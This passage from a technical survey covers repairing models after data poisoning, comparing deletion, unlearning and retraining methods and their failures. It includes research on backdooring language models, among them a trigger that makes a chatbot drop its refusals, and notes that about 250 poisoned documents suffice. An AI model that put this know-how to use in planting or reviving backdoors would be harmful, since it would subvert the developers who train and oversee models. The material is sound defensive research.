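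### Deleting poison at random

Goel and colleagues tested both cases. They used BadNets to poison 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 500 images in each, and trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and a much larger one on CIFAR-100. They then deleted a random fraction $\alpha$ of the poisoned images, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points, and retrained from scratch with the original recipe. They ran every experiment with three random seeds. The random deletion represents a developer who carefully inspects a random sample of the data and finds some of the poison in it.

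Retraining did not improve accuracy on triggered test images when $\alpha$ was below 80%. Even 80% was not enough, and left 100 poisoned images, about 0.2% of the training data. When $\alpha$ reached 100%, retraining was the best of the methods tested. The researchers describe similar trends with 0.2% and 2% poison. On PCam, a collection of medical images with two classes, retraining also did poorly until the developer had identified most of the poison.

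Retraining changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on each CIFAR dataset, averaged over all values of $\alpha$. A developer who tested only ordinary images would therefore have seen normal accuracy whether or not the backdoor had survived retraining.

To test swapped labels, the experimenters chose two similar classes (cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, maples and oaks in CIFAR-100) and gave half the images in each class the other's label, which changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and 1% in CIFAR-100. Here retraining improved accuracy on the two classes steadily as $\alpha$ rose. When the experimenters swapped far fewer labels, the models classified new images about as well as before but still misclassified the mislabelled training images. A network can evidently memorise a few bad labels without applying them to other images. It learns to respond to a trigger in new images more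 easily because all the poisoned images share that trigger.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), another method in the comparison, removed the BadNets backdoor after the developer had identified only 10% of the poison, or 50 images. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the flagged samples than for the rest of the data. It involves no further training, so the model can't relearn the trigger from the leftover poison. But SSD did not undo the effect of the swapped labels, and it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. Goel and colleagues suggest that a backdoor depends on a few parameters, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. Their measurements fit this explanation. Some parameters were about 800 times as important for the backdoor samples as for the remaining data, while the ratio for swapped labels stayed below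 200.

### What "healed" means

*Potion* repeats the BadNets part of this benchmark with an improved version of SSD. It reports the share of poison "healed", which is easy to misread as the share of poisoned samples removed or as the fall in the attack success rate. It is really a ratio of two accuracies on triggered test inputs, both measured against the correct labels:

$$\text{healed} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the repaired model}}{\text{accuracy after oracle retraining}} .$$

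The main figures are averages over both CIFAR datasets, three amounts of poison (100, 500 and 1,000 images) and ten values of $\alpha$ from 10% to 100%. The table also gives results for when the developer knows of only one poisoned image and when they know of all of them.

| Repair | Healed, average | Healed, one image known | Healed, all poison known | Average change in clean accuracy (points) |
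|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | 18.24% | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining without the flagged images | 40.68% | 19.49% | 99.99% | +0.04 |
| SSD | 83.41% | 18.24% | 85.89% | −5.68 |
| *Potion*'s method | 93.72% | 68.01% | 94.50% | −1.41 |

The untreated model already scores 18.24% because it classifies some triggered images correctly, probably partly because some of them belong to the attacker's chosen class anyway. From that baseline, retraining closes about 27% of the gap to the oracle, SSD about 80% and *Potion*'s method about 92%.

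These averages give equal weight to a developer who has found 10% of the poison and one who has found all of it. Retraining was nearly perfect when all the poison was known and nearly useless when only one poisoned image was known, so its average of 40.68% describes neither case. Once the developer has found all the poison, retraining beats *Potion*'s method on both healing and clean accuracy. The comparison with *Potion* is therefore most relevant to developers who have found little of the poison. The flagged sets also contained no clean images, unlike those that the detectors in the previous section produced.

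The 80% threshold does not hold in every setting. If retraining had healed nothing extra at any $\alpha$ up to 80% and everything at 90% and 100%, its average would have been $(8 \times 18.24 + 2 \times 100)/10$, or 34.6%. The reported average is higher, so retraining must have helped at 80% or below in some settings, most likely those with 100 poisoned images, where deleting 80% leaves only 20. Goel and colleagues also claim poor performance up to 80% only for 1% and 2% poison, in a figure that includes results for all three amounts.

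*Potion* also covers two other triggers, using a larger type of network (a vision transformer) and more detailed photographs. Its method's advantage over retraining varied widely. With BadNets on Imagenette, retraining healed 25.8% on average and *Potion*'s method 97.3%. With a faint wave pattern over images from the thousand-class ImageNet collection, the figures were 65.1% and 68.0%. The network had learned that trigger less reliably, and the untreated model already scored 43.9%.

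### When it matters which samples remain

Every image poisoned with BadNets carries the same patch and the same false label, so it should make little difference which 100 of the 500 remain. In Witches' Brew, the attacker instead computes a separate, barely visible change for each image, so that training on the images together pushes the model towards one wrong answer on one target. Some images may contribute more than others, so it may matter which ones remain.

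Li, Li and colleagues tested this by splitting the poison into the images Delta-Influence had flagged and those it had missed. On CIFAR-10, it had flagged 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poison, about 97 of 500 images. They retrained once without the flagged images and once without the roughly 403 missed ones. They did the same on CIFAR-100, where Delta-Influence had flagged 78 of 125 poisoned images.

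| Dataset | Poison deleted | Poisoned images left | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The flagged 19.4% | about 403 | 0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | The other 80.6% | about 97 | 100% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | The flagged 62.4% | 78 deleted, 47 left | 0% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | The other 37.6% | 47 deleted, 78 left | 100% | 72.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack failed with 403 poisoned images still in the data but succeeded with only 97, so the number of leftover images cannot explain the difference. On CIFAR-100, the successful repair left fewer poisoned images than the failed one, so these results do not separate the effect of how many images remained from the effect of which ones remained.

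Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the flagged images account for nearly all of the attack. That is plausible, but only 3.3% of the flagged set on CIFAR-10 was poison, so the successful deletion also removed about 2,840 clean images, while the failed deletion removed none. The method flagged those clean images because they appeared to influence the target's wrong label, and some of them may have helped the attack. Deleting only the 97 poisoned images would show whether removing the clean ones mattered. The failed deletion does show that removing 80.6% of the poison can leave the attack fully intact.

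### How hard BadNets is to remove

Li, Li and colleagues call BadNets relatively easy to remove and say that the defender need not find every poisoned image. The results of Goel and colleagues seem to conflict with this because the two papers looked at different ranges of recall. On BadNets, the detectors compared in *Delta-Influence* found between 67% and 100% of the poison, and the attack success rate was lower when a detector had found more. The Delta-Influence method missed about 5 of 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and about 11 of 350 on CIFAR-100, and retraining then brought the attack success rate below 5%. Both papers' results are consistent with a backdoor that survives when most of the poisoned samples are removed but fails when only a handful remain.

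Li, Li and colleagues also used a different network and a black checkerboard patch instead of a white one. They required only that the model stop giving the attacker's label, even if its new label was wrong. Their detectors also deleted many clean images. Any of these differences could change the threshold.

"Easy" is also relative to the other attacks in that comparison. The frequency trigger survived unless the defender removed nearly all of its poisoned samples. Li, Li and colleagues therefore recommend it over BadNets for testing repair methods. A method that works against BadNets when only some of the poisoned samples are identified may still fail on a trigger that a network can learn from fewer examples.

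### Leftover count and leftover percentage

There are two ways to express the leftover poison as a percentage. One is the share of the original poison that the defender missed, which is 1 minus recall. The other is the share of poison in the remaining training data. When the defender retrains from scratch, the new model never sees the deleted samples, so recall matters only through what it leaves behind:

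$$|P \setminus F| = (1 - \text{recall}) \times |P| .$$

At 95% recall, an attack with 250 poisoned samples leaves about 12, while one with 10,000 leaves 500.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a large amount of clean data can drown out a fixed number of poisoned samples when training language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in all, with three seeds for each combination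 of settings.

The measure of success was the rise in perplexity after the trigger was added to a prompt. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. None of the attacks with 100 documents succeeded. The number of documents needed was therefore between 100 and 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

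Other backdoors gave similar results. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, the group of samples used for one update of the parameters, the attack needed more poisoned samples to succeed. The researchers suspect that the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times for the attack to work.

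They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a ready-made chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed how often the attack succeeded. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service produced the same pattern.

None of these experiments involved deleting poison and retraining. But if a defender deletes 750 of 1,000 poisoned documents at random and retrains from scratch, the dataset is much the same as if the attacker had inserted only 250. Results on how many samples an attacker must insert therefore also indicate how many a defender can miss without the attack succeeding. In the smallest setting of Goel and colleagues' image experiments, 100 poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor, so it is unsurprising that leaving 100 of 500 in the data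 was enough to plant it again.

If a model tolerates at most $k$ poisoned samples, the defender needs a recall of at least $1 - k/|P|$. With $k = 100$, the defender must find 60% of the poison if the attacker inserted 250 documents, 90% for 1,000 documents and 99% for 10,000. An attacker who expects a filter with 90% recall can compensate by inserting ten times as much poison. A larger training set does not help the defender much and gives the attacker more places to hide the documents.

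The evidence for counting leftover samples, rather than measuring their share of the data, is good for simple backdoors in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. It is weaker for image classifiers because the CIFAR experiments kept the training set at about 50,000 images, so the number of leftover samples and their share of the data fell together. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned samples and whether backdoors planted early in training survive a chatbot's later safety training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, so when all the poisoned samples come early, their total number does not alone determine how strong the backdoor is after training.

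Detectors tend to miss the poisoned samples that look most like clean data, and these could be weaker or stronger than the average poisoned sample. In the Witches' Brew test, the number of poisoned samples left was misleading. For swapped labels, the proportion of wrong labels in a class is a better guide than their number, because clean data contradicts them. A count is most informative when the poisoned samples are interchangeable and share a trigger that clean data does not contain.

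### Deletions that activate an attack

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) shows that deleting some of the poison can start an attack as well as fail to stop one. In camouflaged poisoning, the attacker adds a few samples that together have little effect on the model, and later asks the developer to remove some of them, for instance under a right to have personal data deleted. After the developer deletes them and retrains, the remaining samples make the model misclassify a chosen target. The attack is clean-label, and the experiments used the image datasets CIFAR-10, Imagenette and Imagewoof.

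Di and colleagues describe a request to remove the samples that mask the attack, but a detector could presumably have the same effect if it flagged those samples and missed the harmful ones. An attacker might make the masking samples look suspicious on purpose. The defender would then delete only attack samples but end up with a more dangerous model than before. Testing for the original attack after retraining would not reveal the change if the hidden attack had a different target.

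## Retraining from scratch or from a checkpoint

Step 3 of the loop trains a model on the remaining data, and the defender can choose from four starting points. In order of increasing computation, they are the poisoned model, a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any poisoned sample, a clean pre-trained model, and random parameters. The first three save computation by keeping some earlier training, which may carry the effects of the poison.

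### What survives at each starting point

Continued training is cheap because the network already classifies ordinary inputs well, and the defender needs only the model and the cleaned data. But every weight that the poison changed is still in place, and clean data may give training no reason to change it back. In the one-weight model from the previous section, $w$ sets how much the trigger adds to the score of the attacker's class. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so their loss does not depend on $w$ and its gradient is zero. Only weight decay, a routine shrinking of all weights, reduces it:

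$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With the common values $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, ten passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 (about 3,900 steps) shrink $w$ by only 2%. A learning rate of 0.1 would shrink it by 18%. In a real network the trigger shares weights with ordinary features, so clean data disturbs it more than this, but the length of training and the learning rate still matter a great deal.

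Poisoned samples also affect values stored outside the weights. Most optimisers keep running averages of past gradients and use them in later updates. Momentum usually multiplies the old average by 0.9 at every step, so a poisoned gradient has almost vanished after 100 steps. Adam, another common optimiser, also averages squared gradients, usually with a factor of 0.999, so 37% of an old contribution remains after 1,000 steps. Networks with batch normalisation store the average mean and variance of their internal signals, which poisoned samples also shift. The defender can reset the optimiser and re-estimate the normalisation statistics on cleaned data with little computation, so the weights are the main concern.

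A checkpoint from before the first poisoned sample has none of these problems if the defender restores all of it, including the optimiser state, the normalisation statistics and the position in the learning-rate schedule. Loading the old weights but keeping the current optimiser state would bring back the influence of poisoned gradients. To pick the right checkpoint, the defender needs to know the order of the training data, either from a log of the samples in each batch or from the random seed and code that reproduce the order.

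Developers will often find from the log that they have no useful checkpoint. They normally shuffle their data, and if the $|P|$ poisoned samples are scattered at random, the first one comes on average $1/(|P|+1)$ of the way through the first pass. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, that is around the 100th image, usually in the first batch. If a language model sees each document once and 250 documents are poisoned, the first one comes on average about 0.4% of the way through training. Checkpoints help when the poison arrived late, for example because the developer added a new data source halfway through training.

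The defender also has to estimate from the flagged samples when poison first entered training. If the detector missed a poisoned sample that came before all the flagged ones, the chosen checkpoint may already be contaminated. Clean samples flagged by mistake can lead the defender to choose an earlier checkpoint than necessary. It is safer to go by when the attacker gained control of the data source than by the dates of individual samples. If an attacker bought a web domain in March, a checkpoint trained only on data collected before March contains nothing from that attack.

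Starting from a clean pre-trained model gives the defender useful features without having to learn them again. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet to get high clean accuracy. But a pre-trained model may have a backdoor of its own. It may even have been trained on the same poisoned samples, if its developers collected data from the same websites. The defender therefore needs to know who trained the model, when and on what data, and needs the original file, not a copy that someone has since fine-tuned on poisoned samples.

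Retraining from random parameters carries nothing over from earlier training and requires no record of the data order. Poison can then reach the new model only through the remaining data or through something the developer derived from the old data. For example, the poisoned model may have labelled other samples, or the developer may have chosen the training settings because they worked well on the poisoned set.

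### Sharded and sliced training

A developer can prepare for later deletions by training in a way that always leaves a clean checkpoint nearby. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2021 under the name SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Split the training set into $S$ parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice.
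3. To classify an input, let the $S$ models vote.
4. To delete a sample, load the checkpoint saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

One deletion affects one shard. With 20 shards, the developer repeats at most a twentieth of the training. With $k$ deletions spread at random, a given shard escapes all of them with probability $(1-1/S)^k$, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

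$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right].$$

| Samples to delete | Shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 500 | 20.0 |

The saving almost disappears at 60 deletions, which is three per shard. This matches a rule that *MUBox* takes from Bourtoule and colleagues, that SISA is faster only when there are fewer than three times as many deletions as shards.

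Slicing doesn't help much with scattered poison either. If 500 deleted samples are spread across 20 shards, each shard has about 25. With ten slices per shard, the first slice has about a 93% chance of containing at least one, in which case that shard's model must restart training from random parameters.

Imprecise detectors make this worse, because $k$ counts every flagged sample, clean or poisoned. To find the 500 images with the frequency trigger in CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence flagged about 3,760. Even with 1,000 shards, about 977 would need retraining, and each shard's model would be trained on only 50 images.

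The measurements in *MUBox* agree with the calculation. With five shards and 1,000 images deleted from one CIFAR-10 class, the deletions almost certainly reached every shard, and SISA took 0.965 times as long as ordinary retraining. Splitting the data also lowered accuracy before any deletion, since the five voting models scored 83.8% and a single model trained on all the data scored 93.2%.

SISA works better when the poison is concentrated. A developer could put all the data from one website or contributor in the same shard, so one malicious contributor would affect only one of 20 shards, or about 5% of the training. An attacker who contributes through many accounts would defeat this.

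A developer can save the change each batch made to the parameters and later undo the changes from batches that contained deleted samples, instead of going back to a checkpoint. This method, called amnesiac unlearning, took 39% as long as retraining in *MUBox* and lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.0%. It needed 428 GB of storage, compared with 0.22 GB for SISA. Undoing an update does not recreate the model that would have existed without it, because later updates started from parameters it had changed.

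### Editing the trained model

Plain continued training only leaves out the flagged samples. Some unlearning methods also use those samples to find or reverse their effects on the model. This can make these methods faster, but it makes them depend more on the precision of the flagging.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which removed the BadNets backdoor in the experiments of Goel and colleagues, measures the importance of each parameter $\theta_i$ by its average squared gradient. Let $I_i^F$ be its importance for the flagged samples and $I_i^R$ its importance for the rest of the data. If $I_i^F > a\,I_i^R$, SSD replaces the parameter with

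$$\theta_i \times \min\!\left(\frac{b\,I_i^R}{I_i^F},\ 1\right),$$

where the user chooses $a$ and $b$. With $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, a parameter 800 times as important for the flagged samples shrinks to 1/800 of its value, while one that is five times as important stays the same.

SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model as a "teacher" and trains a second copy, the "student". It pushes the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the flagged set $F$ and keeps them close on the remaining data $R$. Training minimises

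$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\big[c_1\,\mathrm{KL}(x)+c_2\,L(x)\big]\;-\;\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}\mathrm{KL}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(x)$ measures the difference between the two models' outputs, $L(x)$ is the ordinary loss, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. The minus sign makes training increase the difference on flagged samples. If the flagged set contains clean images, SCRUB pushes the student away from correct answers. A related method, BadT, trains the student to imitate a randomly initialised network on the flagged samples and the original model on everything else.

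### Where continued training matched full retraining

Li, Li and colleagues compared five ways to remove the effect of the samples that Delta-Influence had flagged: retraining from random parameters, continued training, SSD, SCRUB and BadT. Continued training removed the attacks about as well as full retraining and kept clean accuracy high, with less computation. On Imagenette, it gave notably higher accuracy than full retraining. They recommend either continued training or full retraining as a baseline.

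SSD and SCRUB also removed the attacks but lost accuracy, which Li, Li and colleagues attribute to the clean images in the flagged sets. SSD lost accuracy even with the best of nine combinations of its two settings, chosen separately for each experiment. BadT failed to remove the poison.

When one of the other detectors (spectral signatures, activation clustering or EK-FAC) flagged the images, SCRUB left a model no better than a randomly initialised network. The attack failed only because the model could no longer classify images. Reporting ASR without clean accuracy would have made this look like a successful repair.

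*MUBox* also tested how these methods handle clean samples. Using SSD to unlearn 1,000 ordinary images drawn from all ten CIFAR-10 classes reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 50.1%. SCRUB kept accuracy at 93.3%, but the model still classified all of the deleted images correctly, compared with 90.1% of them after retraining, so SCRUB may have changed the model very little. *MUBox* used the settings from each method's original paper, which may explain some of the difference from the results of Li, Li and colleagues. The averages in *Potion* showed that SSD can also lose accuracy when the flagged set contains no clean images.

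### Where continued training failed

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned samples, with no clean ones in it, and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None of the methods removed every kind of poison tested.

They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 and allowed ten more for the repair. When the Witches' Brew attack poisoned 1.5% of the data, or 750 images, continued training preserved ordinary accuracy but did not remove the attack. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, for ten passes to classify film reviews as positive or negative. This fine-tuning planted a backdoor that a chosen word such as "Disney" activates, and none of the repair methods removed it in one pass.

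Continued training worked much better against indiscriminate poisoning, as these accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images show. Each repair ran for ten passes, and the accuracies are averages over eight runs.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Continued training, all layers | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
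| Continued training, last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from random parameters | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Training all the layers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training only the last layers saves computation, but it left the model worse than no repair. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, SCRUB raised accuracy by almost 15 points in the strongest attack, although they write that it failed completely against indiscriminate poisoning.

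Two proposed explanations for why a short repair can fail to remove poison were tested on linear models, where the ideal repaired model can be computed exactly. First, poison moves the parameters further than the same number of clean samples would, so a short repair cannot move them far enough to undo the effect. Second, poison moves them in directions that clean data hardly affects. In a linear regression, the update from clean data was nearly at right angles to the change needed to remove the poison.

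The second explanation generalizes the one-weight model, in which clean data produces no gradient on $w$. It may also explain why indiscriminate poisoning is easier to undo than a backdoor. Indiscriminate poisoning damages the model's answers on ordinary inputs, which raises the loss on clean data and gives training an error to correct, while a backdoor barely changes that loss.

### Influence that no attack test reveals

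A model can pass every attack test and still carry traces of the deleted samples. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured such traces with a harmless kind of poison. They added random Gaussian noise $\xi$ of standard deviation $\epsilon$ to 1.5% of the training images and kept a record of the noise. After the repair, they took the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to each original image and computed

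$$\frac{\langle g,\ \xi\rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

If the model has no trace of the noise, this value follows a standard normal distribution. An average above zero shows that training on the noisy images still affects the model.

None of the eight methods lowered the values to the level that retraining reaches, for either images or text. Most passed the usual membership test, which uses a sample's loss to predict whether the model trained on it. The noise test does not show that an attacker could use what remains, because the noise never caused errors.

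### Why the results differ

Two studies, one by Li, Li and colleagues and one by Pawelczyk and colleagues, tested Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and got opposite results for continued training. One possible reason is the amount of computation. Pawelczyk and colleagues stopped at 10% of the original training, while Li, Li and colleagues do not state how long they continued, only that it took substantially less computation than a full run.

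The deleted samples also differed. Pawelczyk and colleagues removed all the poison and nothing else. The deletion based on Delta-Influence left most of the poison but removed many clean images that seemed to support the target's wrong label. Without those images, the remaining data may have pushed the model away from that label, giving continued training a useful gradient that it lacked in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study. Running continued training on both kinds of deletion, for several durations, would show which difference matters.

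The depoisoning tests in *MUBox* look more encouraging for fast repairs, but they used simpler attacks. In the backdoor test, the experimenters stamped a four-by-four-pixel patch on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the data, and relabelled them all as class zero. They again gave each method the full list of poisoned images. Most methods, including SSD, SCRUB and BadT, lowered the ASR while keeping accuracy high. A shared patch and a false label are easier for such methods to isolate than the separate, barely visible changes in Witches' Brew. BadT's failure on Delta-Influence's flagged sets, which were mostly clean, suggests that it also needs an accurate list.

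Five methods failed the backdoor test, but a high ASR can also be misleading. One of the five, L-CODEC, made the network assign every image to class zero, so its ASR was nearly 100% and its clean accuracy was 10%. Full retraining had an ASR of about 10% only because the experimenters counted test images whose true class is zero.

*MUBox* does not test plain continued training, but its closest method, $\ell_1$-sparsity, trains further on the remaining data with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The penalty can shrink a trigger weight even when clean data provides no gradient for it. The method removed the patch backdoor, and in the unlearning test on one class it took 6% as long as full retraining. With 2,500 swapped labels, it restored accuracy on the affected classes, but the model still gave many of the mislabelled training images their false labels. With 5,000 swapped labels,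 it balanced accuracy and removal best among the methods tested.

### Suppressed backdoors can return

These comparisons measured attacks immediately after the repair. Min and colleagues tested what happens when someone trains the repaired model again. They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, three dirty-label and one clean-label. They applied five repairs that prune or fine-tune the network using a small amount of clean data, one of which also uses a reconstructed trigger. All five repairs lowered the ASR to a very low level.

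The experimenters then fine-tuned each repaired model for five passes on 1,000 images, including a few with the trigger and the attacker's label. There were less than 1% as many of these as in the original attack, which means fewer than 25 images when 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. The backdoor came back in every repaired model. For two of the best repairs, a pruning method called ANP and a fine-tuning method called FST, the attack success rate rose by about 82 and 85 points on average. Models that had never contained the backdoor kept a low attack success rate after the same fine-tuning.

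The contrast with clean models matters for the loop because detectors usually miss some poison. The samples they miss may be too few to plant a backdoor in a fresh network but enough to revive one in a network that has only suppressed it. A defender who keeps the old parameters may therefore be able to safely miss far fewer poisoned samples than one who retrains from scratch. The experiment does not measure how many, since it put the triggered images in a small fine-tuning set instead of mixing them with tens of thousands of clean ones.

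To see how far each repair had moved the model, Min and colleagues mixed the parameters of the backdoored model $W_0$ and the repaired model $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1 .$$

For most repairs, the ASR of the mixed model was above 20% by the time the two models had roughly equal weight. One repair, exact purification, kept the ASR low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model.

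Exact purification fine-tunes the model on images that carry the real trigger and their correct labels. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the renewed fine-tuning. These images directly contradict the backdoor, so the result fits the explanation of why clean data fails. A developer who knows the trigger can therefore correct the labels of flagged images and train on them instead of deleting them. In a clean-label attack the labels are already correct, so the developer would have to stamp the trigger on images from other classes.

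Developers who don't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it. Path-Aware Minimization, a method proposed by Min and colleagues, trains on reconstructed triggers and computes each update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, the average attack success rate was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after the renewed fine-tuning. The method was less reliable on Tiny-ImageNet, where the success rate for one of the three backdoors tested rose again to 14.3%.

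An attacker may be able to restore a backdoor without retraining the model. Min and colleagues also trained a generator that adds a faint pattern to triggered images, and the patterns raised the ASR on repaired models by 66 points on average. They describe this as a query-only attack, but they built the generator using a retuned copy of the repaired model, which an outsider would not normally have. Patterns made for one repair method reached an average ASR of 32% on models repaired in other ways.

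None of the five repairs continued training on the full cleaned dataset, which would use far more data and could change the parameters more. Min and colleagues therefore do not show that a backdoor returns after such training, but the comparison in *Delta-Influence* does not rule this out. A defender who knows the trigger can check by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on a few triggered images and doing the same to a model that was never trained on the poison. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster, the backdoor had not been fully removed.

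### Choosing a starting point

| Situation | Starting point | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Poison scattered through a shuffled training set, with enough computation for a full run | Random parameters | Labels and settings that came from the poisoned model or data |
| Poison from a source that entered late in training | The last checkpoint before that source | Data order, complete optimiser state and normalisation statistics |
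| Poison only in the fine-tuning data | The original pre-trained model | Who trained it and on what data, and that the file is unchanged |
| Pre-trained model of unknown origin | A different, trusted pre-trained model or random parameters | Whether both models drew on the same sources |
| SISA training, with few flagged samples or all of them in one shard | Slice checkpoints in the affected shards | Which shard and slice hold each sample |
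| SISA training, with many scattered samples | Random parameters for nearly every shard | Whether sharding still justifies its cost in accuracy |
| Indiscriminate poisoning and little computation | The poisoned model, training all layers | Clean accuracy |
| Backdoor or targeted attack and little computation | The poisoned model, as a temporary repair | ASR now and after renewed fine-tuning |
| Known trigger and little computation | The poisoned model, adding triggered images with correct labels | ASR after renewed fine-tuning |
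| Experiment that needs a reference for other defences | Random parameters, or a pre-trained model known to be clean | The same training recipe as for the original model |

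## Repeating removal and retraining

Wherever retraining starts, the new model may still fail the attack test, and the defender then needs another round. A second round can catch poison the first missed, because the new scores come from a model trained on less poison. But each round can also delete more clean samples.

### Why the scores change

Poisoned samples partly hide one another. In the one-weight model used earlier to explain leftover poison, $w$ settles where the pull of the $n$ poisoned samples balances the penalty on large weights. Each poisoned sample's gradient then has size

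$$g = \frac{\lambda w}{n}.$$

With 500 poisoned samples, $w$ is 9.0 and $g$ is 0.018. After the defender deletes 400 of them, $w$ is still 7.5 but $g$ is 0.075. The attack still works, and the gradient from each remaining poisoned sample is about four times as large. Scores that depend on gradient size, such as plain influence functions, would therefore tend to rise for those samples in the second round.

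Extreme samples can also hide less extreme ones by shifting the mean and inflating the standard deviation, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose a class has 90 clean samples with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, nine poisoned samples with the value 20, and one poisoned sample with the value 5. The mean of all 100 is 1.85 and the standard deviation is 5.8, so the sample at 5 is only 0.5 standard deviations above the mean and looks ordinary. After the defender removes the nine extreme samples, the sample at 5 is 4.4 standard deviations above the new mean.

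Rescoring doesn't help if the detector cannot identify the poison at all, as happened with spectral signatures in most of the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*.

### How errors build up

If each round removes a fraction $f$ of the remaining clean samples, a fraction $(1-f)^T$ of the original clean samples is left after $T$ rounds. At 5% per round, about 60% are left after ten rounds.

Detectors tend to flag unusual clean samples, such as photographs of road signs at night. Once these are removed, the next model has fewer night photographs to train on and fits the remaining ones worse, which can make them look suspicious in the next round. Precision also tends to fall as the poison runs out. A detector that deletes the 5% of samples it ranks most suspicious in every round will delete only clean data once the poison is gone. If the poison consists of swapped labels, deleting correctly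 labelled samples also raises the share of wrong labels in the class.

A loop of removal and retraining therefore needs a way to delete only a few samples at a time and a rule for when to stop. One of the most fully specified loops uses a single misclassified input for both.

### Starting from a known target

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) give the procedure as Algorithm 4 in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. The defender supplies the target, the wrong label the model gives it, the training set, the initial parameters $\theta_0$ and a cut-off $c$.

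1. Check whether the current model still gives the target the attacker's label. If it does not, stop.
2. Compute the influence $v_i$ of every training sample on that label.
3. Convert each $v_i$ into an anomaly score $s_i$.
4. Delete every remaining sample with $s_i \ge c$.
5. Train a new model from $\theta_0$ on the rest.
6. Lower $c$ if desired, and return to step 1.

A user's complaint may identify the target, which is the attacked input. Otherwise the defender can search a set of suspect inputs by computing the anomaly scores for each one and ranking the inputs by, for example, their tenth-highest score. An attacked input should have several exceptionally influential training samples, while an ordinary input has many weak influences and few strong ones. This search worked almost perfectly for three of the four attacks that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested. In the hardest case, they hid one target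 among 450 other images. The average of 1 divided by the target's rank was about 0.83, so the target must have come first in at least two thirds of the trials.

**The influence score.** Standard influence measures multiply gradients together, so they give low scores to samples that the model already fits well, whose gradients are small. Poisoned samples often belong to this group because networks learn triggers quickly and confidently. Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem by adding 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The trained models labelled every new zero "airplane", yet none of the four standard measures consistently placed the added zeros among the five most influential samples. Their own measure, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), keeps the direction of each gradient and discards its size:

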